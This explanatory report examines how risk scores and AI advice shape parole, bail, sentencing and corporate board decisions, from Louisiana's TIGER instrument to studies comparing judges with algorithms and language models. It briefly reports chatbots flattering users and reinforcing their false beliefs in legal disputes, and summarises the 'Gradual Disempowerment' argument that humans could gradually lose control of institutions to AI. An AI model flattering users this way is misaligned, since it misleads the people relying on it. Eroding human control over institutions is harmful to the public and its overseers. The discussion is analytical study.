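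The results on rearrest are more encouraging. Berk compared people released before and after the forecasts became routine and followed each for two years. The odds of arrest while under supervision fell by 19% for nonviolent crimes and 34% for violent crimes. By his figures, the share of parolees arrested fell from roughly 35% to 30%. He knew of no other reform at the time that would explain the change, but he acknowledges there may have been one. The board's members had also received a good deal of instruction on using the forecasts, which may have led them to read the rest of the file more carefully. In that case, the project could have improved decisions without anyone following the forecasts.

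Berk reports the board's decisions but not how each member voted, so the study can't show whether the forecasts settled tied votes or influenced every member a little.

In Alabama, a low-risk rating made little difference to an applicant's chance of parole, but opposition at the hearing sharply reduced it, according to an American Civil Liberties Union analysis reported in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026). Alabama does not let applicants speak for themselves at these hearings, so the board may be weighing a low score against an objector in the room.

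### Louisiana, where a score decides who gets a hearing

Louisiana makes some risk scores binding on its parole panels. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which took effect that August, a panel may release a prisoner only if a risk assessment instrument has rated him low risk. The panel can still refuse a prisoner with that rating, so a low-risk score is only advisory.

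Prisoners must meet the risk threshold before they can get a parole hearing, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The statute makes the rating a condition of granting parole and does not expressly forbid a hearing, but a hearing would be pointless for someone the panel can't release. The board keeps its right to decide, but over a smaller group of people. The head of the corrections department, who approves the instrument, now has a large say in who is in that group.

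The instrument is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, according to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and the news site Verite News. They wanted to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling or job training. The score depends mostly on a prisoner's past, including work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and does not count anything he has done in prison to reform. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, although not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole.

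Calvin Alexander was one of them. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before his hearing, officials told him by letter that his moderate rating made him ineligible.

Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history when he appeared before the board in 2021. A prison warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and one board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend. But unlike Alexander, Allen had a panel that could question the score.

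Risk ratings had some formal power even before 2024. The amended statute shows that a low-risk rating used to be one of the conditions for release by majority vote, while a unanimous panel could release people who didn't meet those conditions. Former board members told ProPublica that some colleagues refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating, so such a rating could already block release when the vote had to be unanimous. LSU credits a low score with contributing to the release of Theortric Givens after 44 years in Angola prison.

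The new law also requires a unanimous vote in every case. One vote blocked parole for Ray Soileau, who had assaulted his mother and fought the police, although his offence would have required unanimity under the old law too. According to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026), his mother and the local assistant police chief both asked for his release, and four of the five board members agreed. The fifth considered him a danger to his family, and Soileau must now wait five years to apply again.

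Parole releases in Louisiana have fallen sharply, but the score explains only part of the drop. Verite News counts 185 releases in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the previous two. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and Verite attributes that decline to the combined effect of the 2024 changes, including the score requirement. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) says the governor has largely ceded the parole board's power to an algorithm.

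The timing suggests that the score was not the main cause of the fall in releases. ProPublica reports that releases dropped from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. But the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole counts only 71 releases in all of 2024, or about six a month, so releases must have been about as rare in the seven months before the law took effect. In 2025, the first full year under the score requirement, hearings rose from 343 to 391 and releases from 71 to 114.

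Landry took office in January 2024 and appointed five of the board's seven members. The share of hearings that ended in release fell from 48% in the two years before that to about 26% in the two years after, even though the score requirement should have removed many of the riskier applicants. The board's director also points out that earlier reforms had already released many of the easier cases, which left more people convicted of violent offences in the prison population.

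Between August and mid-December 2024, the board still cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. If panels had released a fifth of the people whose hearings were cancelled, close to the board's rate that year, about 14 more people would have gone home. The board was releasing about six people a month at the time. The estimate leaves out everyone who never had a hearing scheduled.

Keith Jones, a former board member, objected that the score takes away the board's authority. "Why have a parole board?" he asked. Supporters of the law said that it would remove unrealistic applications so that the board could concentrate on the most deserving prisoners. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the score doesn't measure what a prisoner has done to deserve release.

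The state can also waive the score. In August 2025 a special panel released nine immigrants for deportation after spending a few minutes on each case, and ProPublica reports that only one of them would have qualified for ordinary parole. Many prisoners whose scores rule out parole will still leave early because the law gives them time off for good behaviour. The board has begun to review their risk information to decide what supervision they need, so it now helps set the terms of release for people it had no power to consider for parole.

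### AI members and observers on company boards

Several companies have announced AI board members or observers, but there is little evidence so far of how they affect board decisions. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. In 2024 the International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced an AI board observer that can contribute to discussions but can't vote. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced an AI board member with a vote.

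An AI's formal role on a board is a poor guide to its influence. The program VITAL was never legally a director, and in practice the firm treated it as an observer. But the human directors reportedly agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If they kept to that agreement, VITAL could veto investments despite having no legal vote, which gave it more power than an ordinary director has. An AI with a formal vote might have much less influence, because one vote rarely changes the result on a board that usually agrees.

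None of the three companies appears to have published records that would show whether AI advice changes its board's decisions, such as how often the AI disagreed with the directors and what the directors did next. A company could test this by having directors vote privately before and after they read the AI's analysis.

### Can directors rely on AI, and can they ignore it?

Directors' legal duties give them reasons both to seek AI advice and to be wary of it. Delaware's rules matter most in the United States because so many large companies incorporate there. Section 141(b) of the state's corporation law requires directors to be natural persons, so a Delaware company couldn't give software a director's vote, as Samruk-Kazyna did.

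Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence. Software is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, so directors who only asked a chatbot would have a weak claim to have relied on an expert.

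The directors would have stronger legal protection if the finance chief ran the AI analysis, checked it and presented it as her own report, because they would then be relying on an officer. But if they knew that she had pasted in the AI's answer without checking it, a court might well doubt their good faith. How far the protection extends to AI analysis is unsettled.

Ignoring AI advice can also expose directors to legal risk, because they can be liable if they consciously disregard signs of serious trouble, which lawyers call red flags. Suppose an AI system warns a food company's board that one of its plants has a high risk of contamination, and the directors move on without discussing it. If customers later fall ill, shareholders could use the dated warning in the board papers as evidence. They would still have to prove bad faith, which is difficult, and a single alert that looked like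 a false alarm might not be enough. Directors would be much safer if they had questioned the plant manager and recorded why they disagreed with the software, even if they turned out to be wrong. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision.

Delaware also lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. A director who carelessly follows bad AI advice may therefore face less legal risk than one who knowingly ignores a good warning. As in the threshold model of blame, this difference can make a director more likely to follow the advice without changing what she believes.

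Directors must make a good-faith effort to have some system for reporting the company's central risks. It is therefore also risky for a board not to ask for AI warnings, though some may be tempted to do this so that there are none on record to ignore. But if the software issues 200 warnings a quarter, no board can discuss them all, so someone in management has to choose which ones the directors see.

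## How does public reliance on AI press on courts and boards?

A court or board may have to explain why its decision differs from an AI judgement it never asked for. Suppose a judge gives probation to a nurse whose medication error killed a patient. Thousands of people have already described the case to a chatbot, and most were told that the nurse should go to prison. The judge never saw those answers and had no duty to consider them, but reporters now ask why she was more lenient than the AI.

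The worry is that once most people trust an AI's verdict on a case, any court or board that decides differently will have to explain itself. Nobody seems to have tested this claim as a whole. For it to hold, many people must ask about the same case, get similar answers and believe them over the court, and officials must care what those people think.

A good judge should be able to explain her decisions, and having to do so is not bad in itself. It does harm if she changes a sound decision to avoid an argument. Some decision-makers are more exposed to this pressure than others. A judge can publish reasons that respond to a chatbot's output, but a jury gives no reasons. Shareholders who ask a chatbot whether the board should have accepted a takeover bid can vote the directors out, whereas a federal judge is appointed for life.

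### How many people ask AI about the law?

The best figures come from the United Kingdom, where the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 16.3% of those 1,428 had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24.

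The chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone. Some used chatbots to check on professionals, such as by asking whether their solicitor's conduct was normal, and they might well check on a judge too. But most of the conversations users shared were about their own problems, such as faulty goods or a tenancy deposit, and seeking help with those is very different from forming a view on whether a stranger should go to prison.

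American figures are higher and less reliable. Hollenbeck's *Survey* (2026), an article for the transcription company Rev, reports that 65% of Americans have turned to a chatbot for legal help. The British question covered only recent disputes, and Rev sells products to law firms. In Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026), a law firm describes a survey of 1,000 American adults, 42% of whom said they would use AI before contacting a lawyer. The firm says respondents were open to AI for legal questions but not for legal decisions.

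Many people use chatbots without trusting them much. Of the 5,119 American adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in February 2026, 49% used chatbots, but 40% expected AI to make society worse and 59% distrusted the companies involved (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In LEX Reception's *AI Report* (2026), only 32% of consumers trusted an automated AI service to handle an inquiry to a law firm correctly, although LEX Reception campaigns to "keep law human" and has an interest in that answer. None of these figures measures whether people would believe a chatbot over a court.

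### Settling on an AI's forecast

AI forecasts could have their most direct effect on cases that no court ever decides. A claimant will usually accept any offer above what she expects to win at trial, minus her costs. The defendant will pay anything up to what he expects to lose, plus his costs. They can therefore settle when:

(claimant's estimate of her chance − defendant's estimate of her chance) × sum at stake ≤ both sides' trial costs combined

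Suppose $20,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $3,000.

| Estimated chance that the claimant wins | Claimant accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant says 80%, defendant says 40% | $13,000 | $11,000 | Trial |
| Both say 60% | $9,000 | $15,000 | Settlement near $12,000 |
| Both say 40% | $5,000 | $11,000 | Settlement near $8,000 |

In the first row, the claimant wants more than the defendant will pay. If both consult the same AI and believe its forecast of 60%, they can settle and save $6,000 in trial costs. But if the AI wrongly forecasts 40%, the claimant settles for about $4,000 less, and no judge hears the case.

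Chatbots could also make settlement harder if they tend to agree with whoever is asking. One person in the British survey described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to reinforce false beliefs. If chatbots encourage both the claimant and the defendant, the two sides' estimates of the likely outcome move apart and they are more likely to end up in court.

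In a criminal case, a bad forecast could lead someone to plead guilty. Suppose a prosecutor offers a man two years in prison for a guilty plea, and he faces ten years if a jury convicts him. An AI puts the chance of conviction at 30%, which makes the expected sentence at trial three years, so he takes the offer. If the true chance was 10%, the expected sentence was only one year, and he gave up a 90% chance of acquittal.

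Lawyers already make forecasts like these, and software may make better ones. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) notes that simple statistical models have predicted US Supreme Court decisions better than lawyers have. However, a widely used AI could repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas lawyers' mistakes differ from one lawyer to another. Settlements would also hide the AI's mistake, because they produce no ruling to compare with the forecast.

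All of this is conjecture for now. JUSTICE treats two questions as open: whether people act on what chatbots tell them about their disputes, and what happens when they do.

### Jurors, voters and journalists who have already asked

A juror may have asked a chatbot about a case months before being called for jury service. Unlike a juror who asks one during the trial, she has broken no rule. If the judge asks what she has heard about the case, she may honestly answer that she read about the arrest, without thinking to mention the chatbot. Its effect on her opinion may have faded by then. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect faded within months, but those experiments concerned policies, not a particular person's guilt.

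Voters could punish an elected judge for departing from an AI's answer, but probably few would. Suppose a county has 200,000 voters, 5% follow a case closely, and a tenth of those ask a chatbot about it. That makes 1,000 people. If half of them get an answer that conflicts with the judge's decision, and 30% of that half believe the chatbot over the judge, she has displeased 150 voters. These numbers are invented, but each step removes at least half of the remaining voters.

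Chatbots may also give voters conflicting answers about the same case, because the answers depend on how each user describes it. A voter who mentions the victim's children may get a different answer from one who mentions the defendant's clean record. The judge then faces many private opinions that partly cancel out.

A journalist could change that by giving several chatbots the same description of the case and publishing the result. Everyone in the county would then have the same answer to compare with the judge's. A local newspaper could easily copy the University of North Carolina's chatbot jury during a real trial, before the human jury reaches its verdict.

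### How tennis umpires responded to machine review

Officials may also change their decisions because they fear being seen to disagree with a machine. The closest field evidence comes from tennis, which in 2006 began letting players challenge line calls for review by the Hawk-Eye camera system. Officials make the original call without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment. If a player challenges the call, a large screen shows the crowd where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye's assessment replaces the call if it was wrong.

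In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 589 men's tennis matches that had Hawk-Eye review with 109 that did not. Hawk-Eye tracked the ball in both sets of matches, so the researchers could also count mistakes that nobody challenged.

Officials became more willing to call close balls in when their calls were subject to review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they made mistaken "in" calls about 25% of the time without review, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points with review.

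Almog and colleagues suggest that officials changed their calls because a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct than a mistaken "in" call. When officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the reversal normally settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument. In terms of the threshold model of blame, review made this kind of visible mistake worse for officials, and they moved their threshold to avoid it.

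The table covers all balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 close balls | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called in, but out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called out, but in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| **Total** | **13.9** | **12.5** | **9.0** |

Officials' own mistakes fell slightly when a machine could correct them, so they did not seem to get careless. After adjusting for differences between the matches, though, the fall was small enough to be chance. On the hardest serves, those within 20 mm of the line, their mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials' later calls in the same match also shifted away from the kind of mistake it had exposed.

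Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, which leaves some doubt about the cause. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence from individual matches makes their explanation more convincing because it doesn't rely on comparing tournaments.

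Baseball provides a second example. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls before an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.1 million pitches over 12 seasons and found that the strike zone umpires called moved towards the machine's in 2026, by more than earlier trends would predict. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. However, the league also redefined the strike zone that season, so umpires may simply have been applying the new rule.

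Courts differ from both sports in ways that should weaken the pressure. Most importantly, a chatbot's opinion can't reverse a judge's decision. A ball is also either in or out, and Hawk-Eye locates it to within 3.6 mm on average, but no instrument can measure the right sentence for a nurse's fatal error. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing system is very accurate, because people can otherwise dispute its judgement. A trial judge has also heard evidence that a chatbot's users never gave it, and she can say so in her reasons.

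Before 2006, tennis officials were in a position more like a judge's, because television commentators could use Hawk-Eye replays to criticise a call but the replays couldn't change it. Almog and colleagues measured what happened when the sport began reversing calls immediately and in public, so their study can't show how much the replays alone had affected officials. The results would be more relevant to courts if appeal judges began using AI to find rulings worth reversing, because a machine-assisted review could then overturn a trial judge's ruling.

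### Does the public want courts to follow AI?

Public pressure to follow AI is probably weaker than it could be, because people in experiments tend to think AI judges cases less fairly than humans do. Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who, depending on the version, failed to get a refund for a camera, was denied bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had decided the case and others that an algorithm had, and the researchers described both as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, which used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

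Better procedure can close this gap. In the second experiment, giving Smith a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points, and making the decision easy to trace step by step raised them by 0.30. An AI judge that offered both would therefore score about as well as a human judge who offered neither.

Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood Smith's perspective and whether he had a good chance to present his case. The researchers used these ratings to estimate what explained the fairness gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, while the feeling that Smith had no voice accounted for only 2%. This breakdown relies on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check. If it is roughly right, public resistance may weaken as AI systems build a record of accurate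 decisions, and pressure on courts to follow them may grow.

Some people object to AI decisions for reasons other than accuracy. In a survey experiment with 793 students in Switzerland, views on whether AI should decide criminal cases depended on empathy as well as on mechanical objectivity, roughly the impartial application of rules. Socially oriented students were especially sceptical of AI judges because AI lacks empathy. Another survey suggests that people find algorithms fairer for gathering information than for later stages of a decision.

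Most courts that use AI keep a human in charge, and people seem comfortable with that. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,651 participants. Some read about a human judge, some about an algorithm and some about a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. NJB's announcement of a seminar on the study, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, adds that the human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap between judge and algorithm, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In a smaller experiment, 264 people also viewed joint human and AI decisions much like human ones.

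These results suggest that the public does not put strong pressure on courts and boards to obey AI. People seem to want a human in charge, and a judge who rejects an AI's recommendation is clearly in charge. The blame experiments also support this conclusion, since defying an algorithm added little or nothing to the blame the average respondent placed on a judge.

Public opinion may also fail to keep courts from relying too much on AI. If people think a glance at the AI's recommendation is as fair as a careful review, an overloaded court can skip the careful review without losing public support. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", meaning that nominal human oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

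In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the algorithm's decision as part of a story. People may defend an answer more stubbornly if they got it from their own chatbot. Researchers could test this by letting participants ask a chatbot about a real case and then showing them, at random, a ruling that agrees or disagrees with its answer. If those who see a disagreeing ruling trust the court much less than the others do, or demand a much fuller explanation, that would show that public reliance on AI does put pressure on courts.

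### When every reviewer uses the same AI

Widespread reliance on AI could also weaken the checks that catch a judge's wrong decisions. Suppose the losing side's lawyer, an appeal judge and a reporter could each notice an error in a ruling, but each misses such errors 20% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss the error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases.

Now suppose they all use the same AI, which also misses 20% of errors. Each person follows it 70% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgement. None of them is individually worse than before, since (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 20%) is still 20%. But when the AI misses the error, each person's chance of missing it rises to 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2), or 76%. When the AI catches it, that chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Therefore:

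chance that all three miss it = (0.2 × 0.76³) + (0.8 × 0.06³) = 8.8%

The error now survives 11 times as often, although testing each reviewer separately would show no change. The next table varies how often the reviewers follow the AI and how good the AI is.

| How often each person follows the AI | All three miss the error if the AI misses 20% | All three miss the error if the AI misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
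| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 30% of the time | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% of the time | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| 70% of the time | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| Always | 20% | 5% |

Even a much better AI can make the whole system worse. If it misses only 5% of errors and three people each follow it 70% of the time, each person's miss rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, so each would be right to think that the AI had improved their work. But all three now miss the same error nearly three times as often as when they worked independently.

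The calculation exaggerates the loss if the reviewers were never fully independent. Lawyers and judges have similar training and read the same file, so they already share some blind spots, and the true starting figure is probably above 0.8%. The losing side's lawyer also has a strong reason to keep looking after the AI has found nothing. But people may use the same AI more often than they realise. The Next Web reports that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, close to the 49% who use any chatbot. The tool that Los Angeles judges are testing relies partly on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

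When courts and the public use the same AI, an error can also look well supported. If a judge drafts a ruling with a chatbot and a reporter asks the same chatbot whether the ruling is sound, the answer may well be yes, even if the reasoning is flawed. The reporter could then write in good faith that an independent analysis backs the judge.

### Could human control fade while legal powers remain?

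Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of human checks could go much further, with people permanently losing control over governments, economies and culture without any sudden takeover by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why these systems serve human interests reasonably well. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they can't ignore people for long. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers willing to obey it and officials to apply its laws, and those officials can use their discretion or refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, the government depends less on its citizens and has less reason to serve them, even if they can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive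 to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, elections and legislatures continue but matter less. Politicians still make the decisions, but rely more and more on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues say much less about courts. They think AI could conceivably come to interpret laws and even make judicial decisions, and they warn that the law could become too complex for people to deal with directly.

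Judges could come to depend on AI even while keeping all their legal powers. If lawyers used AI to write longer and more intricate briefs, judges might need AI to read them. Rulings could become more intricate too, and soon nobody could follow the case law without help. A judge would still have the legal right to reject the AI's advice, but no practical way to form her own view. This is speculation, and no court described in the research so far has reached that point.

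*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual disempowerment theories, says these theories assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because a society whose courts and government were failing might struggle to keep building better AI.

Experience with risk scores doesn't suggest that reliance steadily grows either. Virginia's judges became less responsive to their tool over time, Pennsylvania's mostly ignored theirs, and Poland stopped profiling unemployed people in 2019. But those tools were easy to give up because officials could do the work without them. A court that needed AI to get through its daily cases would find it much harder to stop using it, even if the law allowed it to.

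It is also hard to tell a loss of control from sensible reliance on good advice, since judges could often agree with the AI in both cases. A court could try to tell them apart by withholding the AI in a small random share of cases each year and asking experienced lawyers to assess the rulings without knowing which had AI help. If the unaided rulings got steadily worse over the years, judges would be losing the ability to decide for themselves, which is the kind of decline Kulveit and colleagues fear.

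## Should a human follow an adviser that is usually right?

If a tool predicts better than a judge, overriding it because her own prediction differs will, on average, make her decisions worse. But being usually right is not enough to justify following a tool. About 5% of the cases in the Dane County data involved a new violent crime, so a tool that labeled everyone safe would be right about 95% of the time but would not help the judge identify who is risky. The case for following a tool depends on whether it separates risky people from safe ones better than she can.

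### Algorithms that did better than judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. Crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing could have fallen by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, but every category fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and racial disparities shrank too.

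The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for minor offenses and jail low-risk people facing serious charges. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the highest.

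A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The model copies a judge's habits but not her day-to-day variation, so inconsistency probably caused a large part of the judges' errors.

These gains assume that courts carry out the model's decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city, where 62 judges received an algorithm's advice and could reject it. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

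A judge may override a tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is not a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

cost of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the people she releases − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of people at random. The algorithm was a simple points system, so this result does not depend on sophisticated AI.

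### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict performance, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the facts in its formula in much the same way.

The difference between the better and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used facts outside the formula. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

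The weaker judges were also the ones who showed the reaction described earlier, becoming harsher after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. A court also could not easily reserve the right to override the algorithm for its best judges, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise and nearly every judge could believe that she belongs to the top tenth.

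These judges also had few chances to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and the prosecutor almost never present. Judges who hold fuller hearings might have better reasons to override the algorithm.

### Dane County, where the tool did worse than the judge

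The strongest evidence against following such an adviser comes from the Dane County trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations had been final, they would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants, without significantly reducing the number of people wrongly released.

Whether that makes the tool worse depends on how bad each mistake is:

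total harm = wrongful releases + (r × unnecessary cash bail orders)

When the outcome was a missed court date, the judge did better than the tool if an unnecessary cash bail order was at least 1.63 times as harmful as a wrongful release. When the outcome was a new violent crime, she did better if the order was at least 0.35 times as harmful. At lower ratios, the data could not show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

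They also found that a judge should follow the tool only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even then, following it avoided less than one error per hundred cases. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

The results from the two places conflict less than they seem to. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Much of this gap may come from where local officials set the cut-off between release and bail, rather than from how well the tool ranked people. The comparison at equal release rates removes the effect of the cut-off. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations because its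 cut-off is too strict. However, the Dane County scores may also have ranked people poorly, as the trial's final report suggested.

### How to score a judge when outcomes are missing

All these studies face the selective labels problem, because nobody knows what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers can get around it when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the algorithm "jail" the ten it rates riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on this kind of difference between judges.

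Angelova and colleagues used the differences to estimate that if a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate would be 14.7%, below the 15.9% among people whom the judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the jailed 17% would have had a rate of only about 9%, so the judges were jailing people who were, on average, safer than those they released.

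That conclusion is fragile because the 14.7% could plausibly be anything from about 13% to 17%, and at the upper end the jailed group would have been riskier than the released group. The claim that most judges do worse than chance is therefore much less secure than the claim that most do worse than the algorithm. Releasing everyone would also increase total misconduct, from about 13 people per hundred arrested to about 15, because more people would be free.

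A judge may also lawfully pursue aims that the tool does not predict, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem. At sentencing, she may imprison a low-risk man because his crime was serious. In the data, that would look like a bad prediction, although she made no prediction. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which studied bail in New York City, counts a decision as a prediction mistake only if it comes from misjudging the risk, not from the judge's own view of which cases should have bail. But researchers cannot observe that view.

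Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law often limits what judges may consider when setting bail. To test whether judges simply cared more about serious crimes, Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan re-examined Kleinberg and colleagues' data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and reached weaker conclusions. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results. Whether it should replace all their decisions depended on how heavily one weighs jailing people against misconduct.

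Even a recorded outcome may be misleading. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that risk tools learn from arrests and convictions, which are only proxies for what people do. If two men commit the same minor offence and only one lives where police patrol heavily, that man is more likely to be arrested. A judge who treats the two alike may be right about their behaviour, but if only one is arrested, she will appear in the data to have been wrong about one of them.

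### Language models as judges

Researchers have also tested language models on legal questions that no later event can settle. In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. GPT-4o gave more weight to precedent than to sympathy, as law students did, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

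They then gave GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident, in which the main question was which state's law applied. The model reached the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem did so about half the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may decide differently.

These results look much better for AI than the Dane County test, in which Llama 3 was harsher than the judge, but the tasks were very different. Llama 3 had to predict behaviour from a short list of facts and decide how much risk was acceptable. GPT-5 had all the relevant papers and a question that the researchers believed had a correct legal answer. Real cases often combine both tasks and also involve disputes about what happened.

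### What does "right" mean when no outcome can settle it?

Some people will read the war crimes experiment as evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge, because the law should not depend on whether a defendant is likeable. Others will say that experienced judges know when a strict reading of precedent would be unjust, and that students and software have not yet learned this. The experiment shows how the decisions differed but not how the case should have been decided, so it cannot show which view is right.

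Several yardsticks could stand in for an outcome, and all have weaknesses.

| Yardstick | What counts as an error | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | A ruling that departs from earlier cases | The earlier cases may be wrong, or may not fit |
| Appeals | A ruling that a higher court reverses | Many losing parties never appeal, and higher courts often defer to the trial judge |
| Usual practice | An unusual sentence | Common sentences may be unjust |
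| Experts who don't know who decided | A ruling that most of them reject | Experts disagree, and may share the same blind spots |

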